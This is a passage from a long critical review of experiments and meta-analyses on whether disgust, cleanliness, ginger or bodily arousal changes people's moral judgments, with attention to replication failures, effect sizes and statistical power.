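The third column belongs to what the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn calls the small-telescopes test. Imagine that an astronomer reports a planet after looking through a toy telescope. A large telescope then shows that anything in that spot is too faint for the toy to have picked up. There may still be a faint planet, but the original sighting was no evidence for it. In the same way, the test asks whether the effect in the replications is too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of finding it. The cutoff is the effect size that the original had only a 33% chance of detecting. For bitters against water, the replication estimate has a standard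 error of about 0.082, so

$$Z = \frac{0.10 - 0.53}{0.082} \approx -5.2$$

An estimate is very unlikely to fall more than five standard errors below the cutoff by chance, so if the drink has an effect, the original study was far too small to detect it.

The equivalence test addresses a separate matter, whether the effect is too small to be interesting in either direction. Ghelfi and colleagues set the limits at a $d$ of 0.30 and −0.30. The upper limit is the closer one for bitters against water, and the calculation is the same as before with 0.30 in place of 0.53:

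$$Z = \frac{0.10 - 0.30}{0.082} \approx -2.4$$

This gives a p-value of .008, so the effect is probably below 0.30. Individual ratings in these studies had a standard deviation of about 14, so 0.30 is roughly four points. The test is therefore evidence against a five-point shift like the one in the wallet example, at least for this drink, but not against a shift of one or two points. The estimate of 0.10 is close to the 0.11 that Landy and Goodwin got by pooling earlier disgust experiments.

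The results for punch make it hard to attribute even that much of an effect to disgust. When the researchers analysed individual participants in one model, those who drank bitters made significantly harsher judgments than those who drank water, but not significantly harsher than those who drank punch. Hardly anyone found the punch disgusting. The researchers point out that any difference from water could come from drinking something with a flavour.

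Defenders of the effect also argue that it depends on people not suspecting a link between the drink and their judgments. Ghelfi and colleagues could check this for 933 participants, of whom 58% had no idea of the hypothesis, 36% had guessed part of it and 6% had guessed all of it. Among those with no idea, judgments averaged 72.4 after bitters and 67.9 after water, a significant difference. Among the rest, they averaged 70.4 after bitters and 74.0 after water, a difference in the opposite direction but not a significant one. Schwarz would predict this pattern, including the overcorrection among those who had guessed at least part of the hypothesis.

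I'd still put little weight on it. The unsuspecting participants who drank punch averaged 72.2, almost the same as those who drank bitters. The drink also influenced who became suspicious. About 61% of the bitter group were at least partly suspicious, compared with 39% of the water group. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, but sorting people by suspicion afterwards can undo that. The researchers also asked about the study's purpose only after participants had rated the taste of the drink, and rating it may have led some of them to guess the purpose.

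The replications are less conclusive about the political claim. Only 162 of the participants were conservatives, and the estimates for them are too imprecise to exclude a modest effect. But they do make a $d$ of 2.21 implausible, and conservatives, like the other participants, judged most harshly after drinking punch. The six stories are also a noisy measure. Their internal consistency was about .50, well below the usual .70, which tends to shrink $d$. Correcting for this would raise the estimate for bitters against water from 0.10 to about 0.14.

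### What the original data looked like

In *From the GRIM archive*, the psychologist Nick Brown (2025) reexamined the data from the 2011 study. He and a colleague had first noticed the study because some of its averages were arithmetically impossible. If 18 people give whole-number ratings, the ratings must add up to a whole number. An average of 1.76 would need a total of 31.68, and the nearest possible total, 32, gives 1.78. This check is called the GRIM test, and seven of the 12 averages in one of the study's tables failed it.

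The authors had accidentally swapped two group sizes. In fact, 21 people had drunk punch and 18 had drunk water. With 21 people, a total of 37 gives a mean of 1.76. After correcting the swap, Brown could reproduce the article's results, apart from small discrepancies in the two political contrasts.

The data file also contained a similar set of ratings that the article never mentions. Participants had apparently rated how appalling each act was, as well as how immoral. The overall effect of the drink had a p-value of .002 for the immorality ratings and .091 for the unreported ones. Brown suspects that the researchers left out the second set because the effect wasn't significant, though he allows that an editor or reviewer may have asked for a simpler story.

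Brown also found that people's answers to the six stories were much less consistent with one another in the bitter group than in the other groups, and that the consistency index was negative among the bitter group's conservatives. He hints that something may have gone wrong with the data. But the bitter group had only six conservatives, and an index calculated from six people can take almost any value. The index was also negative in two of the small political subgroups in the replications by Ghelfi and colleagues. So I don't think the negative value is evidence of misconduct, but it is another reason to distrust the result for conservatives.

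### Whether disgust mainly affects purity

Four of the six stories in the bitter-drink study are about dishonesty, theft or a lawyer's conduct. If disgust affects only purity judgments, averaging over all six would dilute the effect. Horberg and colleagues reported in 2009 that a disgusting film clip made people harsher on purity violations but left their judgments about care and justice largely unchanged, according to *Scents of right and wrong* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). But when Ghelfi and colleagues analyzed only the two purity stories, about the cousins and the dog, bitters still didn't lead to harsher judgments than both of the other drinks.

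Opponents of homosexuality often describe it as disgusting, so disgust might also affect attitudes to gay men. Inbar, Pizarro and Bloom (2011), in *Disgusting Smells Cause Decreased Liking of Gay Men*, put a stink spray on a bin in the corner of a laboratory and asked 61 heterosexual students how warmly they felt towards 19 groups, from 0 to 100. Gay men scored about 5 points higher than heterosexual men without the smell, but about 13 points lower than heterosexual men with it ($p$ = .03). Liberals showed the change as much as conservatives did. The smell had no detectable effect on warmth towards African Americans or the elderly, though it should have lowered those ratings too if it had made people feel more negative about everything.

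Only 11 of the students were men, and the adjusted averages give the sexes equal weight, so those few men strongly influenced them. The smell had no clear overall effect on warmth towards lesbians in this study, but it did in a follow-up that Inbar and colleagues describe briefly, which also replicated the effect on warmth towards gay men. The smell didn't change the students' positions on gay marriage or other political issues. The researchers report that they had also tried several times to shift such positions with disgusting films and pictures, and had always failed. They suggest that any disgust strong enough to change a political opinion is also obvious enough for people to correct for it. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to refute.

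In *So Gross and Yet so Far Away*, Van Dijke, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2017) expect disgust to affect judgments of distant wrongs more than judgments of near ones, partly because strangers were more likely than relatives to carry unfamiliar germs. In two of their experiments, participants either wrote about something disgusting that had happened to them or looked at a picture of a landscape. They then imagined acts happening nearby or far away and judged them on a scale from 1 to 9.

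In the first of these experiments, with 234 people, disgust raised ratings of distant purity violations by 0.78 points ($p$ = .05) and had no clear effect on near ones. The team then ran a larger version with 603 people, in which disgust raised ratings by 0.46 points for distant purity violations and 0.18 for near ones. Only the increase for distant violations was significant on its own, but the difference between the two increases was well within what chance would produce. A study would need about 3,700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. When van Dijke and colleagues combined the two experiments, the influence of distance on purity judgments was barely significant.

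Averaged over near and distant acts, disgusted participants in the larger experiment were somewhat harsher on purity violations ($d$ = 0.21) and no harsher on other wrongs, which is roughly what Horberg and colleagues had found. But the disgust group wrote about an experience while the control group looked at a picture, so the groups differed in more than disgust. The researchers also excluded 66 people from the disgust group for writing about something that wasn't physically disgusting, and those who remained may have been more conscientious than the control group.

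The result also fits poorly with the feelings-as-information theory, even though van Dijke and colleagues base their prediction on it. Participants rated how disgusted they felt before they read the moral stories, and according to Schwarz, naming the feeling should have helped them discount it.

Other experiments differ on which judgments disgust affects. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had participants keep one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water while they judged offences. People with a hand in ice water, which is painful but not disgusting, judged most harshly. In a second study, people with a hand in imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other offences, while people with a hand in ice water did the reverse. Discomfort can therefore make people at least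 as severe as disgust does, and disgust may at most direct that severity towards purity violations.

The newest experiment, by Li and colleagues, points the other way. In it, 36 Chinese undergraduates judged the same six acts in three sessions, two weeks apart, while smelling strawberry, fish or plain water. Each person's ratings could therefore be compared across smells, which most disgust experiments don't allow. Participants judged care violations, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly when smelling fish than when smelling strawberry. The fishy smell made no difference to their judgments of purity violations, such as drinking urine. Strawberry is a pleasant smell, so it may have made people more lenient, rather than the fish making them harsher. Participants also held the bottle under their noses, so they almost certainly knew where the smell came from.

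The same study included 93 children aged three to six. Only the four- to five-year-olds showed an effect, rating both kinds of violation more harshly under the fishy smell than under the neutral one. According to the paper, this suggests that smells affect judgment broadly in early childhood and more selectively later. An effect in one age band out of several could easily be due to chance, and 36 adults are too few to overturn the purity findings. But nobody seems to have repeated the campus smell experiment on the scale of the bitter-drink replications, so small studies like this one still make up much of the evidence on smell.

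### Weak inductions, reversed effects and dishonesty

Some null results are weak evidence about disgust because the experiment may not have disgusted anyone. Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (*The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, 2023) repeated a Japanese study of 78 students that had found a $d$ of 0.88. They asked 498 adults online to spend six minutes writing about either a sickening experience or what they had done at home the day before. Participants then judged acts such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and using macadamia nuts in brownies when the recipe calls for walnuts. The effects were all between −0.05 and 0.03.

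At the end, however, those who had written about something sickening rated their disgust 3.72 out of 7, and those who had written about home rated it 3.87. The researchers asked this last to avoid alerting people to the source of their feelings. The disgust may have faded by then, or the task may never have produced any. Van Dijke and colleagues used a similar writing task in a larger experiment but asked about disgust straight afterwards, and the ratings were 3.25 and 1.28 out of 5. The Japanese replication is therefore good evidence against a large effect of this online task, but only weak evidence against the amplification hypothesis.

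In other experiments, disgust seemed to make people more lenient. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity*, Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2014) flashed pictures of disgusted faces too briefly for participants to notice them. On average, participants then found it more acceptable to harm one person to save several. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the direction of the change depended on how easily participants were disgusted in general. A follow-up, *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions*, reports the same pattern when participants could gain real money by being dishonest.

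If disgust pushes some people one way and others the opposite way, the average effect could be near zero even though many individuals' judgments change. But a moderator that can reverse the effect can fit almost any set of results, and this one needs a large independent test like the one body consciousness has had. A disgusted face also differs from a bad smell because it shows that somebody else disapproves or feels sick, and the viewer may not feel any disgust.

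Kugler, Noussair and Hatch (2021), in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, tested whether disgust makes people behave less ethically. They repeated three experiments by Winterich, Mittal and Morales with 1,239 participants, using three ways of inducing disgust and three measures of unethical behaviour. Disgust had no effect on average in any of the experiments, though it could still have opposite effects that cancel out. The experiments also measured participants' own behaviour rather than how harshly they judged others.

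## Experiments that reduce disgust: handwashing and ginger

A bad smell adds disgust that has nothing to do with the act being judged. Even if it reliably made people harsher, that wouldn't explain why they condemn acts when there is no smell. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (2022), compare the smell to a tailwind, which speeds up a bicycle but isn't what normally moves it. They argue that to find out whether a feeling normally drives a judgment, researchers have to reduce the feeling and see whether the judgment softens.

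These experiments try to reduce integral disgust, which is disgust at the act itself. Suppose someone reads about a man urinating in a public swimming pool and rates it 50 out of 100 for wrongness. If 20 of those points come from queasiness and the rest from beliefs about hygiene and consideration, a treatment that removes all of the queasiness should lower the rating to 30, and one that removes a quarter of it should lower the rating to 45. If queasiness only accompanies the judgment, as the rationalists think, the rating should stay at 50 however well the treatment works. Lower ratings would therefore count against the rationalists, but a small drop could mean either that disgust matters little or that the treatment was weak.

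### Clean words and clean hands

The first experiments of this kind used cleanliness, on the theory that it should have the opposite effect to disgust. In *With a Clean Conscience* (2008), Schnall, Benton and Harvey had 40 students make sentences out of scrambled words. For half of the students, many of the sentences included words such as "pure" and "washed". All the students then rated how wrong six acts were from 0 to 9, including keeping the money from a found wallet, eating one's dead dog and using a kitten for sexual arousal. The students who had seen the clean words averaged 4.98, compared with 5.81 for the others. This difference ($d$ = −0.60) was just short of significance ($p$ = .064), and only the kitten story showed a significant difference on its own.

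In the second experiment, 43 students watched a disgusting clip from the film *Trainspotting* and then moved to another room to make their judgments. About half had to wash their hands on arrival, supposedly because it was a staff room. Those who washed judged less harshly ($d$ = −0.85). On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated keeping the wallet money 4.62, compared with 5.73 among those who hadn't washed.

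Neither experiment quite tests integral disgust. The clean words didn't change how disgusted the students said they felt. Washing may have removed disgust, but that disgust came from the film, so at best the experiment shows that washing can undo the effect of incidental disgust. The researchers didn't measure disgust after the washing because they feared drawing attention to it. They also had no group that skipped the film, so the results don't show that the film made anyone harsher.

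### The replications and the ceiling

Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both experiments at Michigan State University with the original materials. They registered their plans in advance and recruited enough students to have a 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. Schnall writes in a piece for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that she reviewed the proposal beforehand.

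| Experiment | Original $d$ (participants) | Replication $d$ (participants) | 95% confidence interval of the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean words | −0.60 (40) | −0.01 (208) | −0.28 to 0.26 |
| Handwashing after a disgusting film | −0.85 (43) | 0.01 (126) | −0.34 to 0.36 |

Both original findings also failed the small-telescopes test. The intervals still allow an effect of about 0.2 in either direction. People who pay close attention to their bodies didn't respond differently from others, although the scale that measured this attention was unreliable, especially in the first replication. The only notable change to the procedure was that the sink was outside the room where participants made their judgments.

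Schnall objected in *Clean Data* (2014) that the Michigan students had judged too harshly for the experiments to work. A participant who thinks an act is far worse than 9, the top of the scale, can soften a little and still answer 9. In the control group of the first experiment, 38% of the Michigan answers were 9, compared with 28% of the original ones. In the second experiment, the figures were 44% and 28%. Schnall concluded that this ceiling effect made the replications uninformative.

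Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan replied in *Hunting for Artifacts* that the ratings were still sensitive enough to show women judging more harshly than men, with a $d$ of 0.41 in one replication and 0.69 in the other. In the original study, 70% of the control group had given the kitten story the top rating, yet it was the only story with a significant effect. When the replicators removed everyone who had chosen the top answer to a story and compared the remaining participants, they again found no significant differences.

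This last analysis could hide a softening of judgments. If cleanliness moves people from 9 to 8, they stay in the clean group's average, while similar people in the control group still answer 9 and are excluded. The counts in the reply allow a better check. If cleanliness softens judgments, the clean group should choose the top answer less often. In the first replication, the clean group chose it 39% of the time and the control group 38%. In the second, both groups chose it about 45% of the time. So the ceiling probably isn't hiding an effect of the original size.

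The replicators then ran the word experiment online with 736 students from the same university and found a $d$ of −0.05. Schnall doubts that the word task works online, where nobody can check that participants are concentrating. She had also suggested that Midwestern students might be too conservative for the original stories. But more of this sample identified as liberal than as conservative, and conservatism made no difference to the effect of the words.

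Counting replications makes the evidence look stronger than it is. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience* page, part of an online catalogue of replications, lists three failures, three successes and one mixed result. One of the successes had 60 participants and a $p$-value of .08. Another, *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* (Huang, 2014), found that words about cleanliness led to milder judgments only among people who put little effort into their answers. FORRT lists two attempts to repeat that finding, and both failed.

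### Clean people who judge more harshly

Other researchers predicted that cleanliness would make people's moral judgments harsher, and found that it did. *Feeling clean makes us harsher moral judges* (Jarrett, 2010) describes three studies by Chen-Bo Zhong and colleagues. In the first, 58 students came to a laboratory full of spotless equipment, and half of them cleaned their hands with an antiseptic wipe. Those who did judged issues such as pornography and littering more harshly. In the other two studies, participants read a passage about having either clean hair and fresh breath or greasy hair and foul breath, and those who read the clean version judged more harshly. In the third study, they also ranked their own moral character higher compared with their peers, which statistically accounted for their harsher judgments.

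The last two studies also fit poorly with the amplification hypothesis. People who read the more disgusting passage, about greasy hair and stinking breath, were more lenient than the other group.

Helzer and Pizarro (2011), in *Dirty liberals! Reminders of physical cleanliness influence moral and political attitudes*, also found that reminders of cleanliness made people harsher, in this case about sexual acts. The reminder was a sign asking people to use hand wipes to keep the laboratory clean, according to APS's *No Such Thing as Clean Politics*. In Helzer and Pizarro's other study, people who stood near a hand-sanitiser dispenser described themselves as more conservative. Burnham (2020), in *Are liberals really dirty?*, failed twice to repeat the dispenser result. Pooling the original study with these two failures and a third from another team gave a very small effect. Burnham didn't repeat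 the study on sexual acts, which bears more directly on moral judgment.

*Cleanliness is Next to Morality, Even for Philosophers* (Tobia, Chapman and Stich, 2013) tested whether the smell of Lysol, a disinfectant, changes moral judgments. The researchers handed out questionnaires, some scented with Lysol, to 168 students at a bus stop and 117 people queuing at a philosophy conference. Students with scented questionnaires judged other people's acts more harshly than students with unscented ones, while philosophers with scented questionnaires judged them more mildly. The smell had no significant effect in either group when people judged the same acts with themselves as the person involved. The researchers handed out the scented and unscented questionnaires at different times instead of assigning them randomly to individuals, so the crowds may have differed in other ways.

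Zhong and colleagues suggested how cleanliness could make moral judgments milder in some experiments and harsher in others. A vague sense of cleanliness might make the act being judged seem less bad, while cleaning oneself might make one feel virtuous and therefore stricter with others. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan point out that this explanation doesn't fit the original handwashing experiment, in which participants cleaned themselves and judged more mildly.

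Cleanliness could make moral judgments milder under some conditions and harsher under others, but a theory that allows both is much easier to confirm by accident. If cleanliness has no effect, a study will find significantly milder judgments about 2.5% of the time. Counting harsher judgments as support too raises this to 5%. If the direction may also vary among four separate groups, such as students and philosophers judging themselves or others, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. Researchers would need to specify in advance whose judgments will become milder and whose will become harsher, and so far such predictions haven't held up well.

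Ross, van Aert and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion about the wider research on the psychological effects of washing. In *The role of meta-analysis and preregistration in assessing the evidence for cleansing effects*, a reply to Lee and Schwarz, who consider the effects robust, they argue that publication bias and flexible analysis make the evidence unconvincing. The largest and most careful tests of whether washing changes moral judgment found no effect, and it isn't clear whether an effect would make judgments harsher or more lenient.

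### Ginger

*The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments* (Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel, 2019) came much closer to testing integral disgust. Ginger reduces nausea, which is why some people take it for motion sickness. If the disgust people feel at an immoral act is partly real nausea, ginger should weaken that disgust. If the nausea also makes people judge the act more harshly, ginger should make their judgments milder.

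Tracy describes the procedure in an essay for SPSP. The team filled hundreds of capsules with either ginger powder or sugar. Neither the participants nor the assistants running the sessions knew who had taken which. After 40 minutes, participants read about acts and rated how wrong each one was. Annoyance at the experimenter may inflate ratings in a room that stinks, but here everyone swallowed a capsule, so annoyance can't easily explain a difference between the groups.

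*Ginger Has A Surprising Effect On The Way You Make Decisions* (McCall, 2019) reports that the first of the four studies had 242 participants. It used pictures and didn't involve moral judgment. Ginger reduced disgust at moderately disgusting pictures, such as rotten meat, but not at very disgusting ones, such as a man vomiting into a toilet. The other three studies measured moral judgments.

| Study | Participants | Acts judged | Result with ginger |
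|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 306 | Purity violations | Milder judgments of moderately severe acts |
| 3 | 497 | Purity violations | No general softening; people more aware of their bodies no longer judged more harshly than others |
| 4 | 504 | Violations of all five original foundations | Milder judgments of moderately severe purity violations only |

People who took ginger judged moderate purity violations less harshly, including urinating in a public pool, eating fully sanitised faeces and buying an inflatable sex doll that resembles one's receptionist. Ginger made no difference to judgments of more severe purity violations, such as a family cooking its dead dog for dinner, or to judgments about harm or fairness, such as drink-driving or failing to tip a server. The researchers had a separate group rate how severe the acts were, and they registered their prediction that ginger would affect only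 the moderate ones, so they didn't pick out this category after seeing the results.

The softening was probably modest. With two equal groups, a difference becomes significant at a $d$ of about 0.22 for 306 people in total and about 0.17 for 504. If ratings have a standard deviation of 14, as in the bitter-drink replications, those thresholds are about 3 and 2.5 points out of 100. An effect near these thresholds would be too small to make someone who condemned the man in the pool approve of him, though it could change the judgment of someone who was undecided.

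Tracy thinks people rely on their gut feelings when they have no firm opinion about an act, which would explain why ginger affected only the moderate cases. Schwarz's theory makes the same prediction. But the picture study suggests a simpler explanation, which is that ginger didn't reduce strong disgust. Its failure to change judgments of the most revolting acts is therefore only weak evidence that disgust doesn't influence them. Judgments of severe acts may also be subject to the ceiling effect that Schnall complained about.

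Ginger might also have settled a slightly upset stomach unrelated to the stories, in which case the experiments would be about incidental disgust. The results for harm and fairness make this less likely, because queasiness that people mistake for disapproval should affect those judgments too, unless it affects only acts that already seem gross. Steckler's dissertation, *The causality of moral judgments* (2017), describes six ginger studies and likewise reports no effect on judgments about harm in either of the two that tested it.

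Study 3 is the main weakness. It repeated Study 2 with more people, and the general softening didn't reappear. This doesn't rule out the effect, because a study of that size would still miss a true $d$ of 0.22 about 30% of the time. Study 3 did find that the more body-aware participants judged more harshly after taking sugar but not after taking ginger. This fits feelings as information, but the same trait made no difference in the large experiments by Johnson, Wortman and colleagues, and a subgroup finding doesn't make up for failing to replicate the main effect.

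### A drug that calms the body

Gray and colleagues ran a related test with propranolol, a beta-blocker that dampens bodily arousal such as a racing heart. Healthy young adults took either the drug or a placebo, without knowing which, and judged both everyday wrongs, such as lying, and unusual purity violations, such as sex with a corpse. For the purity violations, the drug changed how much people's ratings of how disgusting an act was contributed to their moral judgments. It didn't do this for everyday wrongs, and it didn't directly change how wrong people thought either kind of act was.

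This counts against the broad claim that gut feelings drive moral judgment. It is weaker evidence about disgust, because propranolol doesn't treat nausea, and someone with a calm pulse could still feel sick at the thought of a corpse.

Gray and colleagues also argue that people infer how harmful an unfamiliar act is partly from how disgusting it seems. If so, ginger could soften a judgment by making the act seem less harmful. A rationalist could then say that beliefs about harm still determine the judgment, but would have to admit that nausea had influenced those beliefs.

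### How firm the ginger result is

The ginger studies are the best remaining experimental evidence that disgust at an act helps cause people to condemn it. They are more convincing than the handwashing studies because each had several hundred participants, used a placebo and tested a specific prediction made in advance. But they all come from one research group, and they support an effect only on judgments of mild purity violations, which are a small part of what people judge.

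Independent evidence is scarce. *Zmírňuje experimentální utlumení znechucení přísnost morálního usuzování?* (Domes, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, describes a conceptual replication of Studies 2 and 3. Participants took ginger or a placebo, judged purity violations and completed a measure of how sensitive they were to signals from their own bodies. A single student project can't confirm or overturn the original result, and there doesn't seem to be a large replication by another team. Such a replication would need about 1,050 participants, roughly twice as many as the largest ginger study so far, to have a 90% chance of detecting a $d$ of 0.2.

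## What the meta-analyses of disgust and moral judgment show

Most disgust experiments were too small to show much on their own, and the large ones tested only a few ways of disgusting people. Pooling the results gives a more precise average and allows comparisons that no single team could make. In 2015 Landy and Goodwin pooled the experiments on incidental disgust and found a very small effect. Ten years later another team reported an effect almost four times as large, mostly because they included different kinds of studies.

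### Fifty experiments, published and unpublished

Landy and Goodwin searched four databases, asked researchers who had published studies for unpublished ones, and posted requests on mailing lists for psychologists and philosophers. They found 50 tests of the amplification hypothesis, 19 of them unpublished. They included only studies that induced incidental disgust before or during a moral judgment, which excluded surveys of trait disgust sensitivity, experiments on how much people like certain groups, and experiments that made people feel clean without disgusting them.

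On average, disgust made judgments harsher by a $d$ of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). This is about a point and a half on the wallet story, and it accounts for roughly 0.3% of the variation in people's judgments. The published studies averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. Three studies measured punishment in economic games. Two of these had the largest effects of all the studies, 1.34 and 1.44, but only 45 and 30 participants. Without the three game studies, the average falls to 0.08.

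The difference between 0.17 and 0.03 suggests publication bias, though it could be due to chance ($p$ = .09). A funnel plot is another way to check for this bias. It shows each study as a dot, further right if its effect is larger and higher if its estimate is more precise. Without publication bias, large studies should cluster near the true effect at the top, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides below them. If researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results, the lower left of the plot will be sparse, as it was for the published disgust studies.

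A procedure called trim-and-fill estimates what the average would be if the plot were symmetrical. It removes the most extreme small studies on the right until the remaining dots are balanced, and takes their centre as the true effect. It then restores the removed studies and adds an imaginary mirror image of each one on the left. If the centre were 0.05, for example, the mirror image of the bitter-drink study, at 1.16, would be at −1.06. The corrected estimate is the average of the real and imaginary studies. For the published disgust studies, the procedure added ten imaginary ones and lowered the average from 0.17 to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10.

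That correction is rough. Trim-and-fill treats any lopsidedness in the results as the result of missing studies, but small experiments may really have larger effects. For instance, a stench in a small laboratory experiment may be more disgusting than a paragraph on a screen. About two-thirds of the variation among the 50 results is more than chance would produce, so real differences of this kind are plausible, and the procedure may have corrected for studies that nobody ever ran. However, Simonsohn and two colleagues have criticised trim-and-fill for correcting too little, and Landy and Goodwin responded by using a version that usually adds more studies.

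The unpublished studies are better evidence because they were actually carried out. Some may have stayed unpublished because they were badly run, but most reported that their methods had disgusted people. Their average effect is 0.03, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.16, which is consistent with both no effect and an effect of 0.11.

### Taste, smell and purity

Landy and Goodwin also compared ways of inducing disgust. Where they could, they calculated separate effects for purity violations and other wrongs, so the table has more effects than there were studies.

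| How the experiment induced disgust | Number of effects | $d$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste or smell | 8 | 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Sight | 35 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
| Imagination, reading or memory | 17 | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.17 |
| Other methods, including hypnosis, sounds and touch | 13 | 0.01 | −0.15 to 0.16 |

The larger effects of taste and smell fit the oral rejection theory, and the larger effect of smell also fits the pathogen avoidance theory. The differences in the table were significant ($p$ = .04), but only marginally so when each study contributed a single effect ($p$ = .09).

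The figure for taste and smell also depends heavily on the bitter drink experiment. Judging by the counts in the article, the eight effects come from four studies with 286 participants: the bitter drink, the fart spray at Stanford and two small smell studies that found little effect. Weighted by number of participants, the four studies average about 0.39. Without the bitter drink study, the average is about 0.22. If the 11 replications by Ghelfi and colleagues replace that study, the average is about 0.06. The case for a special effect of smell now depends mainly on the Stanford experiment.

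Disgust had no larger effect on judgments of purity violations ($d$ = 0.10) than on judgments of other wrongs ($d$ = 0.11). This counts against theories that disgust mainly affects judgments of acts involving food, sex or the body, and fits the feelings-as-information theory better. But the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a difference of about 0.1 in either direction, and since the average effect is only 0.11, a difference that large could mean that disgust affects only purity judgments.

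### Neutral acts

Landy and Goodwin found 13 studies that tested the moralization hypothesis by having people judge acts that weren't wrong. The average effect was 0.21, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.37. Oddly, the more ambitious hypothesis has the larger estimate, and there are reasons for caution in the individual studies. The six published studies averaged 0.33 and the seven unpublished ones 0.14. The three largest effects come from the two small economic games with the extreme results and the second hypnosis experiment, in which readers grew suspicious of Dan. The median of the 13 effects is 0.12.

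The largest unpublished effect, 0.41, comes from a study of 218 people that used a foul smell. The smell seems mostly not to have disgusted them, so disgust probably didn't cause their harsher judgments. The later experiments by Jylkkä and colleagues, which found no moralization with 510 participants, are more informative than this average.

### Disapproving of the experimenter

Landy and Goodwin think even 0.11 is probably too high, because most methods of disgusting people also give them something to disapprove of. In the clip from *Trainspotting*, a drug addict searches a filthy public toilet for his drugs. Viewers may feel sick at the toilet, but they may also disapprove of the addict. Someone seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed that the experimenter didn't clean it. An experimenter who deliberately exposes people to something nauseating without warning also wrongs them slightly. Participants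 who are already thinking about one person's bad behaviour may be more willing to condemn the man with the wallet.

If this is what happens, disgust itself may have no effect. Disgust would also lose its supposed advantage over anger in these experiments, which is that it can be induced without showing a wrongdoer. Pictures of rotting animals or insects on food show no wrongdoer, but participants could still disapprove of the experimenter for choosing to show them. Landy and Goodwin recommend asking participants afterwards whether the procedure irritated them. A stronger test would ask a random half of participants to agree in advance to smell something foul, and have the other half come across it unannounced. If disapproval is responsible, the smell should make only the second group's moral judgments harsher.

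For these reasons, Landy and Goodwin call 0.11 a plausible upper bound. Their point about disapproval is fair, but other problems lower the estimate. Unreliable sets of stories shrink $d$, and some participants may have noticed the source of their disgust and corrected for it, so the true effect could still be slightly above 0.11.

The average doesn't show that disgust is special either. Piazza and colleagues point out that most of the experiments compared disgust with a neutral state or with sadness, which involves little arousal. They describe two studies by Cheng, Ottati and Price that also induced fear, grief and excitement. Each of these made people's judgments harsher than a neutral condition did, by about as much as disgust. In a follow-up, fast music led to harsher judgments than slow music. The ice-water result of Olatunji and colleagues fits this pattern. General arousal, which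 isn't directed at anyone, could therefore explain whatever effect remains.

### The dispute with Schnall and the size of a decisive experiment

Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, who ran the Stanford smell experiment, disputed Landy and Goodwin's interpretation of the results in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. Landy and Goodwin (2015) defended their interpretation in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*.

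The data partly support both sides. In the meta-analysis, the four experiments that Schnall's team published in 2008 have overall effects of 0.75 for the smell, 0.13 for the dirty room, 0.04 for the memory and 0.27 for the film. The pooled results follow a similar pattern, with larger effects for smell and taste than for sight, and larger effects for sight than for memory. If disgust mainly affects people who pay close attention to their bodies, as Schnall's team had suggested, an average over everyone understates the effect on those people. Landy and Goodwin couldn't test this suggestion because too few studies had measured the trait, but the later experiments by Johnson, Wortman and colleagues count against it.

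The two sides disagree most about how much the effect matters. Schnall and her colleagues wrote in 2008 that in moral judgment "most of the action is in the quick, automatic, affective evaluations" people make. An effect that explains 0.3% of the variation is weak evidence for that claim. But as Landy and Goodwin acknowledge, it doesn't refute the claim, because the feelings that matter might be reactions to the act itself, such as anger at a thief.

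More experiments of the usual size won't settle whether the true effect is 0.11 or zero. For two equal groups and the conventional 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{0.11^2} \approx 1{,}296$$

Here 1.96 is the significance cutoff in standard errors, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% of studies to pass it. Landy and Goodwin's more exact calculation gives 1,299 people per group, or 2,598 altogether, which is more than half of the 5,102 participants in all the studies they collected. The average study had about 100 participants, which gives a power of about 9% if they were split into two equal groups. Even the largest study, with 375 participants, would have failed to detect an effect of 0.11 about four times in five.

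### A later estimate almost four times as large

Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025), pooled 101 studies with 18,180 participants. They report that disgust makes moral judgments and attitudes more severe ($g$ = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.49) and conclude that the data support the amplification hypothesis.

| Studies pooled | Number of studies | Estimate |
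|---|---|---|
| Landy and Goodwin: all experiments | 50 | 0.11 |
| Landy and Goodwin: published only | 31 | 0.17 |
| Landy and Goodwin: unpublished only | 19 | 0.03 |
| Salvo and colleagues: all studies | 101 | 0.40 |
| Salvo and colleagues: momentary disgust | 61 | 0.30 |
| Salvo and colleagues: trait disgust sensitivity | 40 | 0.54 |

The headline figures measure different things. Of the 101 studies, 49 were correlational, meaning the researchers only measured how disgust and moral views go together. Excluding the trait studies lowers the estimate from 0.40 to 0.30. The collection also includes only peer-reviewed articles in English, so the fair comparison is with 0.17, the average for published experiments in the earlier meta-analysis.

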